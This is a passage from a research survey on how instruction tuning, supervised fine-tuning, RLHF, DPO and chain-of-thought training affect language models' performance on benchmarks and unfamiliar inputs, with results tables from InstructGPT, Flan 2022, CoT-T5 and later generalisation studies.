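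All these examples also leave out the SFT model. More careful prompts could get GPT-3 to do the same things, which suggests the underlying ability came from pretraining. OpenAI took this view in its announcement, describing the training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do. Post-training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.

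Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, was unsure whether RLHF explained the generalisation to other languages and code. Andresen (2022) reports in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* that Ouyang told an interviewer he suspected it "just comes from the diversity of different use cases" among customers. This would fit the earlier evidence that more varied instructions help models even without RLHF. But nobody tested the idea by training a version of InstructGPT on less varied prompts.

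Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them further with RLHF on ordinary conversations. The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, improved. The researchers presumed that the models had become better at following instructions in general. The improvement is stronger evidence of transfer to code than a selected example, but the researchers did not compare RLHF with SFT on similar conversations, which might have helped as much.

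The only benchmark in the InstructGPT paper that involves another language is translation from French into English, and both the SFT model and InstructGPT did worse on it than GPT-3. This shows that a model can become more likely to follow instructions while getting worse at a task that depends on knowledge of the language. The result is consistent with the French story, because translating into English and following a French instruction are different skills.

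### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave more as people want can reduce its performance on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an *alignment tax*. The table shows results for the largest models without solved examples in the prompt. The HellaSwag scores are accuracy, the translation scores are BLEU, and the other two are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

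| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

RLHF without the pretraining term lost almost 15 points in translation, and adding the term recovered about two-thirds of that loss. The term also recovered more than three-quarters of the loss on SQuADv2 and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it hardly helped on DROP. The repair was incomplete, but it barely changed human preferences for the model's outputs.

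Most of the fall on DROP already appears in the SFT model, so RLHF was not the only cause. But when the prompt included four other passages with solved questions, the SFT model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 35.3, so the ability had not disappeared. The SFT model may have stopped giving answers in the form the test expected. On translation, however, the model trained with plain RLHF did far worse than both GPT-3 and the SFT model, even with solved examples.

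The team also tried to repair the losses in the 1.3-billion-parameter model by strengthening the KL penalty. Even at 100 times its normal strength, the penalty did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it greatly reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other text. The pretraining term covers a wide range of such text.

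Later work found the same conflict in other models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as the reward rose, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Several standard remedies reduced these declines but also lowered the reward. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposed restricting the direction of parameter updates.

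RLHF does not always reduce benchmark performance, however. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found severe losses in small models, but after RLHF their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on most benchmarks when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about the same when it did. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because plain RLHF made OpenAI's much larger model slightly worse at HellaSwag, one of the tests on which Anthropic's larger models improved. The two companies used different data and training recipes, and Anthropic's tests did not include translation or DROP. Neither result supports a general rule that RLHF helps or harms performance on tasks outside its training data.

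### RLHF without SFT, and with an equal budget

The InstructGPT experiments did not include RLHF without SFT. Bai and colleagues came closer to testing this by starting RLHF from a model trained with *context distillation* instead of human-written example responses. Context distillation trains a model to behave as though a set of sample conversations always preceded the user's message, and they considered it much more like prompting than SFT. RLHF from that starting point produced useful assistants, so a separate stage of SFT on human-written responses is not essential.

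Ouyang agreed in an interview about the project, Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*. He said SFT helps with getting started but is "not necessarily required", since solved examples in the prompt can sometimes produce responses good enough to rank. His co-author Ryan Lowe said SFT is useful when a model writes terrible summaries, because ranking them teaches it little and it is better to show it some good ones. RLHF then makes finer adjustments.

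The other missing experiment would give SFT and preference training the same amount of data. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, did this with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 to 20,000 training examples, split in different proportions between example responses and ranked pairs. For the ranked pairs they mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They ran separate tests on summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

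With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, a mixture of SFT and preference data worked better, often with most of the examples going to preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. Preference data can therefore improve a model more than the same number of additional example responses, which suggests that InstructGPT's lead over its SFT baseline did not come only from having more data.

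Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO alone did not teach it to show its steps in the required format. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT largely fixed this and raised scores on mathematics and similar tests by 15% to 20%. But Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of task, and DPO, unlike PPO, does not learn from new responses generated during training. Their results help in deciding how to divide a budget between SFT and DPO, but they don't show which method generalises better to unseen tasks.

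Ouyang and colleagues suggested a further comparison with a model trained to imitate responses that human judges had rated as good. This would keep much of the preference information but remove the reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained models in roughly this way and sold access to them under the InstructGPT name. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong forum post with replies that draw on OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were not trained with RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on human-written responses and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO for the later text-davinci-003.

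The post's author had spent months attributing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF, and many others had made the same assumption. Some of the highly rated outputs may have come from models that did have RLHF, so RLHF could have influenced the model indirectly. But anyone impressed by how well text-davinci-002 handled a new task in 2022 was using a model whose own final training was supervised.

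## Late 2022 to 2023: Adding chain-of-thought to instruction tuning

In 2022 researchers found that very large language models solved many more arithmetic problems if the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. At first this was only a prompting technique. By the end of the year, Chung and colleagues at Google had added written reasoning to instruction-tuning data, in the project that people now cite as evidence for RLHF.

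Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote step-by-step solutions to eight arithmetic problems and put them in the prompt before each new question. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model could also reason step by step without such examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. The table shows each method's percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

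| Prompt | PaLM (540 billion parameters) | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 56.9 | 48.7 |

PaLM was a base model, while text-davinci-002 had already had supervised tuning. Both improved greatly when they wrote out steps, and Kojima and colleagues saw the same pattern in the original GPT-3, so the ability to benefit from this must come from pretraining. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 57.5% with just "Let's think". With "Don't think. Just feel." it scored 18.8%, about the same as with no added phrase.

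Wei and colleagues also tested why the reasoning helped. When they replaced it with a row of dots, the models did about as well as with examples that had no reasoning, so producing more text before the answer was not enough. Reasoning placed after the answer didn't help either. The models therefore seem to have needed their own intermediate results, since the order should not have mattered if the examples had only made relevant knowledge easier to use.

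Both teams found that the method worked only in very large models. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the gains appeared at around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning that made their answers worse.

Writing out steps did not help with every kind of question. It lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but guessing would get about half of these right, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues worded the request for an answer differently, the model scored 54.3% without writing out steps, and doing so no longer gave it an advantage.

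### What Flan 2022 added

Chung and colleagues called their training recipe Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which Chung co-wrote, describes its contents and tests its parts. Flan 2022 combines the data behind FLAN, T0 and *Super-NaturalInstructions* with further datasets for dialogue, programming and reasoning, for a total of 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Only nine of the tasks include written reasoning, according to *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023), a later project that aimed to correct this imbalance.

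Longpre and colleagues left out human feedback, partly because little such data was public, and considered it an open question how far models could improve without it. They cite Chung and colleagues for evidence that instruction tuning alone can make people prefer a model's answers when requests are open-ended, a benefit usually credited to RLHF.

Longpre and colleagues tuned copies of the 3-billion-parameter T5, leaving out one part of the recipe at a time to measure what each contributed. They tested the models on two benchmarks that were not in the tuning data. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than the average human rater. The models attempted BIG-Bench Hard both with and without written reasoning. The scores below are for prompts without solved examples. The last two rows show the same base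 model tuned on older collections, which had no chain-of-thought prompts.

| Training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answer | BIG-Bench Hard, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Without reasoning data | 47.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Without input inversion | 41.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| Without balanced sources | 45.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 27.6 | 18.6 |
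| FLAN data from 2021 | 41.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 |
| P3, the collection behind T0 | 46.1 | 26.0 | 23.4 |

Removing the reasoning data from training cut the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning by almost half. It also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.8 points, although the model answered those questions without writing out its reasoning. Training on written reasoning can therefore also improve direct answers.

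But leaving out input inversion or the balancing of sources lowered the written-reasoning score even more, and leaving out few-shot prompts lowered it almost as much. The four losses add up to 69.3 points, about twice the full model's score, so the parts must depend on one another rather than each adding a separate share.

The drop from 33.9 to 18.2 when Flan 2022 lost its reasoning data probably exaggerates what that data added. Models tuned on the two older collections scored 26.0 and 23.4 with written reasoning, so a good recipe without chain-of-thought could evidently do better than 18.2. The full Flan 2022 recipe scored 7.9 points more than the better of the older collections.

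*Input inversion* makes a new task from an existing example by swapping some of its inputs and outputs. Suppose an example contains a question about how many pens Dana has after buying six packs of four, the working, and the answer, 24. Ordinarily, the model is given the question and has to produce the working and the answer. An inverted task might give it the working and the answer and ask for the question, or give it the question and the answer and ask for the working. Longpre and colleagues added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones in the dialogue, programming and reasoning data. The older collections already contained some inverted examples, such as FLAN's requests to write a positive film review.

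Removing input inversion caused the largest loss on MMLU, 8.6 points, but made no difference on familiar tasks. We would expect this if inversion helps by adding variety. Some of the inverted examples also contained written reasoning, which complicates the comparison with the reasoning data.

Balancing the sources means choosing how often the model trains on each one, so that a huge dataset doesn't crowd out a small but useful one. To guide this choice, the team gave all the sources equal weight and then removed them one at a time. The MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 46.8 without the reasoning data, to 45.7 without the 2021 FLAN data, and to 44.7 without the part of P3 that FLAN had not included. Removing the reasoning data had a much larger effect on the average across five tests of written reasoning, which fell from 41.4 to 29.1. However, these tests included GSM8K and StrategyQA, which were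 also in the training data, so this drop is weak evidence about unseen tasks.

Longpre and colleagues found that including solved examples in just 5% of the training prompts (making them "few-shot") considerably improved a model's performance on prompts without examples. They had expected training on few-shot prompts to make the model worse at following instructions without examples.

### More tasks, with diminishing returns

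The same group tuned five sizes of T5 on random selections of tasks, from eight up to the whole collection. Scores on MMLU rose *log-linearly* with the number of tasks $n$, much as performance on unseen tasks had in *Super-NaturalInstructions*:

$$S(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n,$$

where $b$ is the gain from each doubling. If this holds exactly, going from 8 tasks to 16 adds as much as going from 900 to 1,800. The early tasks are therefore cheap improvements, and the later ones still help but cost far more for each point gained.

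Only the smallest of the five models reached its best MMLU score before training on the full collection, so even fairly small models benefited from far more than FLAN's 40 or so training tasks. However, performance on the training tasks themselves peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, although less in larger models. A broader mixture can therefore make a model better at new tasks but slightly worse at those it was trained on.

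The number of training tasks doesn't fully explain how well a model performs. OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, scored 49.1 on MMLU without solved examples, slightly less than the 50.3 of the 3-billion-parameter Flan model. Yet Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks used to train OPT-IML-Max were also in Flan 2022. The two models, neither of which used RLHF, differed in pretraining, architecture and how their prompts were written, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the similar scores. It does show that a well-trained small model can match one nearly 60 times its size.

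Instruction tuning also gave models a better starting point for training on a single task. The team trained both T5 and Flan-T5 (the version tuned on Flan 2022) further on single tasks. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher accuracy, including on new tasks such as inference from medical notes. In some cases, usually when there were few training examples, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a T5 trained on the task. Some of the tasks in this comparison were already in Flan-T5's training data, which gave it an advantage. Even so, supervised training alone can produce a general model that outperforms one trained specifically for the task.

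### Reasoning for a thousand tasks

Flan-T5 was still poor at chain-of-thought. Kim and colleagues found that it often wrote no reasoning when told to think step by step, so they had to force it to produce at least eight tokens before its answer. They suspected that nine reasoning tasks, alongside 1,827 without reasoning, were too few for a small model.

People had written few explanations suitable for training, so the team used Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, to generate more. Three of the researchers wrote sample explanations covering 26 groups of tasks. They then gave Codex these samples with a new question and its correct answer, so it only had to explain the answer, not find it. The explanations were still poor in some areas, such as arithmetic, and the team filtered out bad ones.

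The resulting CoT Collection has 1.84 million explanations across 1,060 tasks from Flan 2022. The tasks are less varied than 1,060 sounds, because each prompt applied to a dataset counts as a separate task. The team left out sentiment analysis, sentence completion and some other kinds of task because Codex's explanations for them were short and uninformative.

Kim and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 on this collection to produce CoT-T5. The table shows average accuracy on 27 datasets from BIG-Bench Hard, again without solved examples.

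| Model | Written reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| CoT-T5, 3 billion | 38.4 | 36.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| CoT-T5, 11 billion | 42.2 | 42.6 |

The paper's headline gains, 4.34 points for the smaller model and 2.60 for the larger, are measured differently. The 4.34 is the smaller model's gain with written reasoning, and the larger model gained 3.63 on the same measure. The 2.60 is the larger model's gain when its scores for written reasoning and direct answers are averaged.

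The practical gain was smaller than either figure. Before the extra training, both sizes of Flan-T5 scored higher when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning. Most of the improvement in the written-reasoning scores only closed that gap. When each model uses its better method, CoT-T5 leads by only 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.6 at 11 billion. At 11 billion, CoT-T5 still scored slightly higher when it answered directly.

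Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite for Flan-T5 on this benchmark, with 33.9 for written reasoning and 26.2 for direct answers. The two papers' written-reasoning scores are close, but their direct-answer scores are 11 points apart. Kim and colleagues scored direct answers to multiple-choice questions by checking which of the allowed options the model gave the highest probability. This method doesn't penalise badly formatted answers, which may explain much of the difference. Whether chain-of-thought seems to help Flan-T5 therefore depends partly on how researchers score direct answers.

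The comparison between CoT-T5 and Flan-T5 also leaves open whether the explanations were responsible, because CoT-T5 had more training. In a more informative second experiment, the team trained the untuned 3-billion-parameter T5 on explanations for 163 of T0's training tasks, then tested it on the kinds of task that T0's creators had held out. T0 at the same size averaged 51.4. The new model averaged 59.9 with written reasoning and 57.0 without it, despite training on 644,000 examples instead of T0's 12 million.

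This is good evidence that training on reasoning can improve performance on unseen tasks, even when the model writes no reasoning at test time. But the explanations came from Codex, a much more capable model, so T5 may have gained some of Codex's knowledge as well as a habit of reasoning. On 23 of the BIG-Bench Hard datasets, Codex scored 52.8 with direct answers and the larger CoT-T5 scored 48.0.

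Training Flan-T5 on 10,000 explanations spread over all 1,060 tasks (fewer than ten per task) gave better results on BIG-Bench Hard than training it on 180,000 from the nine original datasets (20,000 per dataset). Earlier studies of instruction tuning, which used data without any reasoning, had also found that a wider range of tasks helped.

### A test in five languages

Kim and colleagues also tested whether explanations could help small models reason in other languages. They used ChatGPT to translate 60,000 to 80,000 examples into each of five languages and trained a separate copy of mT0 for each language. The model, which has 3.7 billion parameters, had already been instruction-tuned in many languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems in several languages.

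| Model | Korean | Russian | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 0.0 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| mT0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| mT0 with explanations in the tested language | 7.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 |

The explanations raised every score, though the best model still solved fewer than one problem in six. General instruction tuning, even in many languages, had not been enough for a model of this size to solve such problems in Korean.

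Kim and colleagues did not train mT0 on the same explanations in English and then test it in Korean, so their experiment does not show how much the language of the data mattered or whether Korean reasoning requires Korean training data. Flan-T5 is a poor substitute for that test because its base model had learned mostly from English text. Kim and colleagues described the work as a toy experiment and left cross-lingual transfer for later research.

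### Where written reasoning helps

Most of the evidence for training on explanations comes from BIG-Bench Hard, which suits chain-of-thought unusually well. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Among datasets outside the categories of mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, written reasoning improved results most on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its tasks do involve logic or counting, though, such as working out where a person ends up after walking a certain number of steps in various directions.

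Across the papers, chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it. Sprague and colleagues doubted that this small difference was a real advantage, because the model does more computation when it writes its steps, and using the same amount of computation to generate several direct answers might have helped as much.

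They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Written reasoning produced large gains on mathematics, up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but little or no gain on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. This suggests that asking a model to write out its reasoning would help little on history questions, for example.

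Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to see which benefited from chain-of-thought. A model might plan by turning a word problem into equations, then execute the plan by solving them. Chain-of-thought mainly helped with execution. The model did better still when it wrote the equations and passed them to a separate program to solve. The benefit to execution fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the reasoning must come before the answer, since intermediate results are useful only if the model can build on them.

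Written reasoning can reduce accuracy outside mathematics. Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude solved examples from two legal and two medical datasets. When the examples included explanations, ChatGPT's average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 39.7%, and Claude's from 60.9% to 51.7%. Training on explanations worked better than prompting with them. After training on 64 examples with explanations from each dataset, the larger CoT-T5 averaged 69.0%, compared with 66.6% for a Flan-T5 trained on the same examples without explanations. CoT-T5's earlier training also contributed to that lead.

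Sprague and colleagues studied prompted reasoning in models available by September 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, commonly with SFT on written reasoning followed by RLVR (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). The pattern Sprague and colleagues found may not hold for these models. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without writing out their steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text.

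## 2023 to 2024: RLHF and supervised fine-tuning tested on unfamiliar inputs

InstructGPT's test prompts came from new customers, but through the same service as its training prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well RLHF works on unfamiliar inputs. Kirk and colleagues designed experiments to measure this, comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling, all based on LLaMA 7B. They presented the results at a 2024 conference.

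The first task was summarisation. The SFT model learned from about 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and the reward model learned from human comparisons of such summaries. The test on familiar inputs used other Reddit posts, and the test on unfamiliar inputs used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

The second task was following instructions, using models that Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had already trained and released for *AlpacaFarm*. They trained their SFT model on 10,000 instructions with responses by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. People compared the model's outputs on another 10,000 instructions, and PPO training used 20,000 more.

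Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions. The first, familiar set came from the same automatic process as the training data. The second, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions from five public collections, including a request to turn a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song. The third contains instructions with several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

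GPT-4 compared each output with a reference, either a human-written summary or a response from text-davinci-003. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won.

### Higher scores and smaller losses

The table ranks the methods on each unfamiliar test and compares their generalisation gaps. A higher-scoring model can have a larger gap, because the gap measures only how far the score drops from familiar to unfamiliar inputs.

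| Unfamiliar test | Ranking by score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Multi-step instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, familiar or not, but its drop in score from familiar to unfamiliar inputs was clearly smaller than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions. In direct comparisons of the models' outputs, RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions.

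Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning grows as inputs become less familiar. The summarisation results don't fit this well, because the change from Reddit posts to news articles is also large, yet RLHF's advantage was similar on both.

Response length may explain part of the advantage on multi-step instructions. Dubois and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling raised the average length from 278 characters to 570, that PPO produced even longer responses, and that both human and model judges preferred longer ones. A model that usually writes short answers may also skip some of the steps, but it could correct this fault by writing more, without understanding unfamiliar instructions any better.

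GPT-4's judgements matched those of human raters 69% to 74% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. In a small check on the news summaries, however, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference for 6 of 25 articles and the SFT model's for only 2. Human raters saw no advantage for RLHF, preferring each model's summaries to the reference 30% of the time. This is a reason for some caution, but the sample is too small to overturn the main result.

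These experiments tested new inputs more than new tasks. Unlike the FLAN and T0 teams, Kirk and colleagues did not hold out whole types of task. The task was still summarising when the input was a newspaper article, and the separate steps of the multi-step instructions resemble ordinary requests. Kirk and colleagues also did not test a change of language.

Even on unfamiliar instructions, most of the improvement over the base model came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In human evaluations by Dubois and colleagues on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, the untuned LLaMA beat text-davinci-003 6.5% of the time, the SFT model 44.3% and the RLHF model 55.1%. An SFT model trained on all 52,000 available examples won 40.7% of the time, so RLHF's 11-point gain over SFT probably did not come from seeing more instructions.

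Dubois and colleagues also trained the SFT model further on only the responses that people had preferred, much as Ouyang and colleagues had suggested. The model then scored 37.9%, lower than before this training, so imitating the preferred responses did not produce the benefit of RLHF.

### What best-of-16 sampling shows

Best-of-16 sampling uses the reward model but does not change the SFT model's parameters. It beat RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news articles, so the improvement over SFT in summarisation did not require reinforcement learning. RLHF did better at following instructions, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why.

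The reward model matched people's choices in 75.8% of comparisons between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of comparisons between news summaries. People also agree with one another less often about the news summaries, so the 4.2-point drop may not reflect a loss of ability.

Best-of-16 sampling had the same generalisation gap as SFT. If the reward model had become worse at choosing summaries of news articles, best-of-16's performance should have dropped more than SFT's. The reward model probably still chose well, but the SFT model's summaries were worse.

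The following calculation shows why the quality of the candidates matters so much. If the SFT model writes a good summary with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good summary in 16 attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

This is 81% when $p = 0.1$ but only 28% when $p = 0.02$, and even a perfect reward model could not improve on that.

The reward model also has to be accurate enough to help. Kirk and colleagues ran further experiments with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. Reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters did no better than guessing, and best-of-N only began to improve on SFT above 350 million. At 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-N again ranked first, followed by RLHF and then SFT. This ranking held when the test posts were longer or more positive than the training posts, or came from other parts of Reddit. However, another reward model produced the scores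 in these experiments, and scoring this way favours methods that aim for high rewards.

### The same test on newer models

For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained only the last fifth of the layers of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, to save computation. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with two newer base models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They compared PPO with GRPO, here using a reward model trained on human preferences, and with DPO, which learns directly from ranked pairs. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against the reference summaries after training only on Reddit data.

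| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

All three preference methods did much better than SFT on news, and about equally well, despite their very different gaps. PPO's gap is negative partly because it made the model worse at summarising Reddit posts, while DPO has the largest gap because it summarised them so well. Since DPO matched the two reinforcement learning methods on news, the improvement seems to come from the preference data rather than from reinforcement learning.

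Broader supervised data helped almost as much. When Karouzos and colleagues included news summaries in the SFT data, the model scored 57.3 on news without any preference training. News was no longer unfamiliar to that model, but a developer who knows which inputs to expect could also add them to the SFT data.

RLHF had a much smaller advantage with the other base model, OLMo-3-7B. The SFT version scored 39.0 on news, compared with 41.7 for PPO and 42.8 for GRPO. Both reinforcement learning methods had larger gaps than SFT. How much RLHF helps on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends heavily on the base model, even among models of similar size. Neither study included a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

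### Less varied outputs

Models trained with RLHF also produced summaries that varied much less in wording and meaning than those from SFT models. Kirk and colleagues tested this by generating 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no clear difference.

In the OPT experiments, the largest SFT model's summaries of the same post scored 0.79 for variety of wording and 0.45 for variety of meaning. After RLHF the scores were 0.07 and 0.06, so a second summary of the same post would have been nearly the same text. Summaries of different posts remained as varied as before, at 0.87 for wording and 0.73 for meaning. With LLaMA, summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike.

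This loss of variety matters to someone who wants ten ideas for a story, though it may not to someone who wants one good summary. It also occurs without reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO cut the variety of meaning from 0.46 to 0.24.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective helps explain the loss. Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher. It therefore predicts that people would prefer that summary only 62% of the time. But Kirk and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05, and with this value the ideal RLHF model would write the better summary

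$$e^{0.5/0.05} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

times as often as the other. A slight preference becomes a near certainty.

Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties made the outputs less varied and generally worse. In theory, a stronger penalty should bring back some variety, because the ideal solution moves closer to the SFT model as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio would be only about 1.6. They did not explain the discrepancy, but PPO probably failed to find the ideal solution. A better training method might therefore preserve more variety, though Kirk and colleagues suspect that some trade-off would remain.

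Win rates can hide this kind of loss. Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on news summaries written by a stronger model. These models scored highest on news, but about 10% of their summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written summaries. The judge, GPT-5-nano, compared summaries one article at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across articles.

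### Why RLHF might generalise better

Kirk and colleagues did not test why RLHF scored higher, but they cite an essay by Goldberg (2023) that proposes several reasons. Two resemble Lambert's. The first is that SFT trains the model to reproduce one wording of a valid answer, though Goldberg doubts that this matters much. The second is that SFT never shows the model which answers are bad.

Goldberg relies most on an argument from OpenAI's John Schulman. If a model doesn't know when a certain bridge opened and SFT trains it to reply "1932", it may learn to state dates confidently whether or not it knows them. Reinforcement learning can penalise wrong guesses, which encourages the model to say when it doesn't know. Goldberg did not test this either. Even if the argument is right, it can't easily explain better news summaries, because the article already contains the facts.

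In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to learn from the model's own outputs and from bad answers. In one experiment, when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, training on fresh outputs from the current model worked better than training on older ones. Fresh outputs made little difference when the reward favoured responses of average length, which the starting model already wrote often.

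Making bad answers less likely also helped, and this benefit was largely separate from the benefit of using fresh outputs. In the experiments on forgetting that Lambert describes, by contrast, negative feedback made no discernible difference. However, the two sets of experiments measured different things. Tajwar and colleagues measured how well the models achieved the reward, not how well they coped with unfamiliar inputs.

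Another possibility is that learning to judge an answer is easier than learning to write one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) started from the puzzle that generating and scoring new responses adds no human information, because the reward model's information about people's preferences comes entirely from their comparisons. They proved that, under idealised conditions, RLHF should reach the same solution as training directly on those comparisons.

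Swamy and colleagues used DPO to train two models from the same SFT model for the same number of steps. They trained the first on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the second, they generated 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The second model's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for the generated summaries barely helped, which suggests that the number of the model's own outputs does not explain the improvement.

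If the advantage exists because judging is easier than writing, it should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and the advantage fell to about 1 point. It disappeared when they instead rewarded summaries for matching the wording of a particular human-written one. To judge by that standard, a reward model would have to know the human summary, and could then simply copy it.

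This explanation has the best experimental support, although Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using preferences rather than RLHF with SFT, and they used a familiar kind of post. It also fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that the reward model stayed accurate on news articles while the SFT model's summaries got worse.

Some theoretical work examines how well RLHF generalises, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper limit on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the limit. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features well, which is hard to guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. A limit on RLHF's error also doesn't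 show that SFT would do worse.

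## 2023 to 2024: How much the pretrained model could already do

In the human evaluations by Dubois and colleagues, most of the improvement over untuned LLaMA came from SFT. Pretraining may already have supplied the model's abilities, in which case SFT mainly changed how it responded. The improvement therefore does not show that SFT taught the model most of what it could do.

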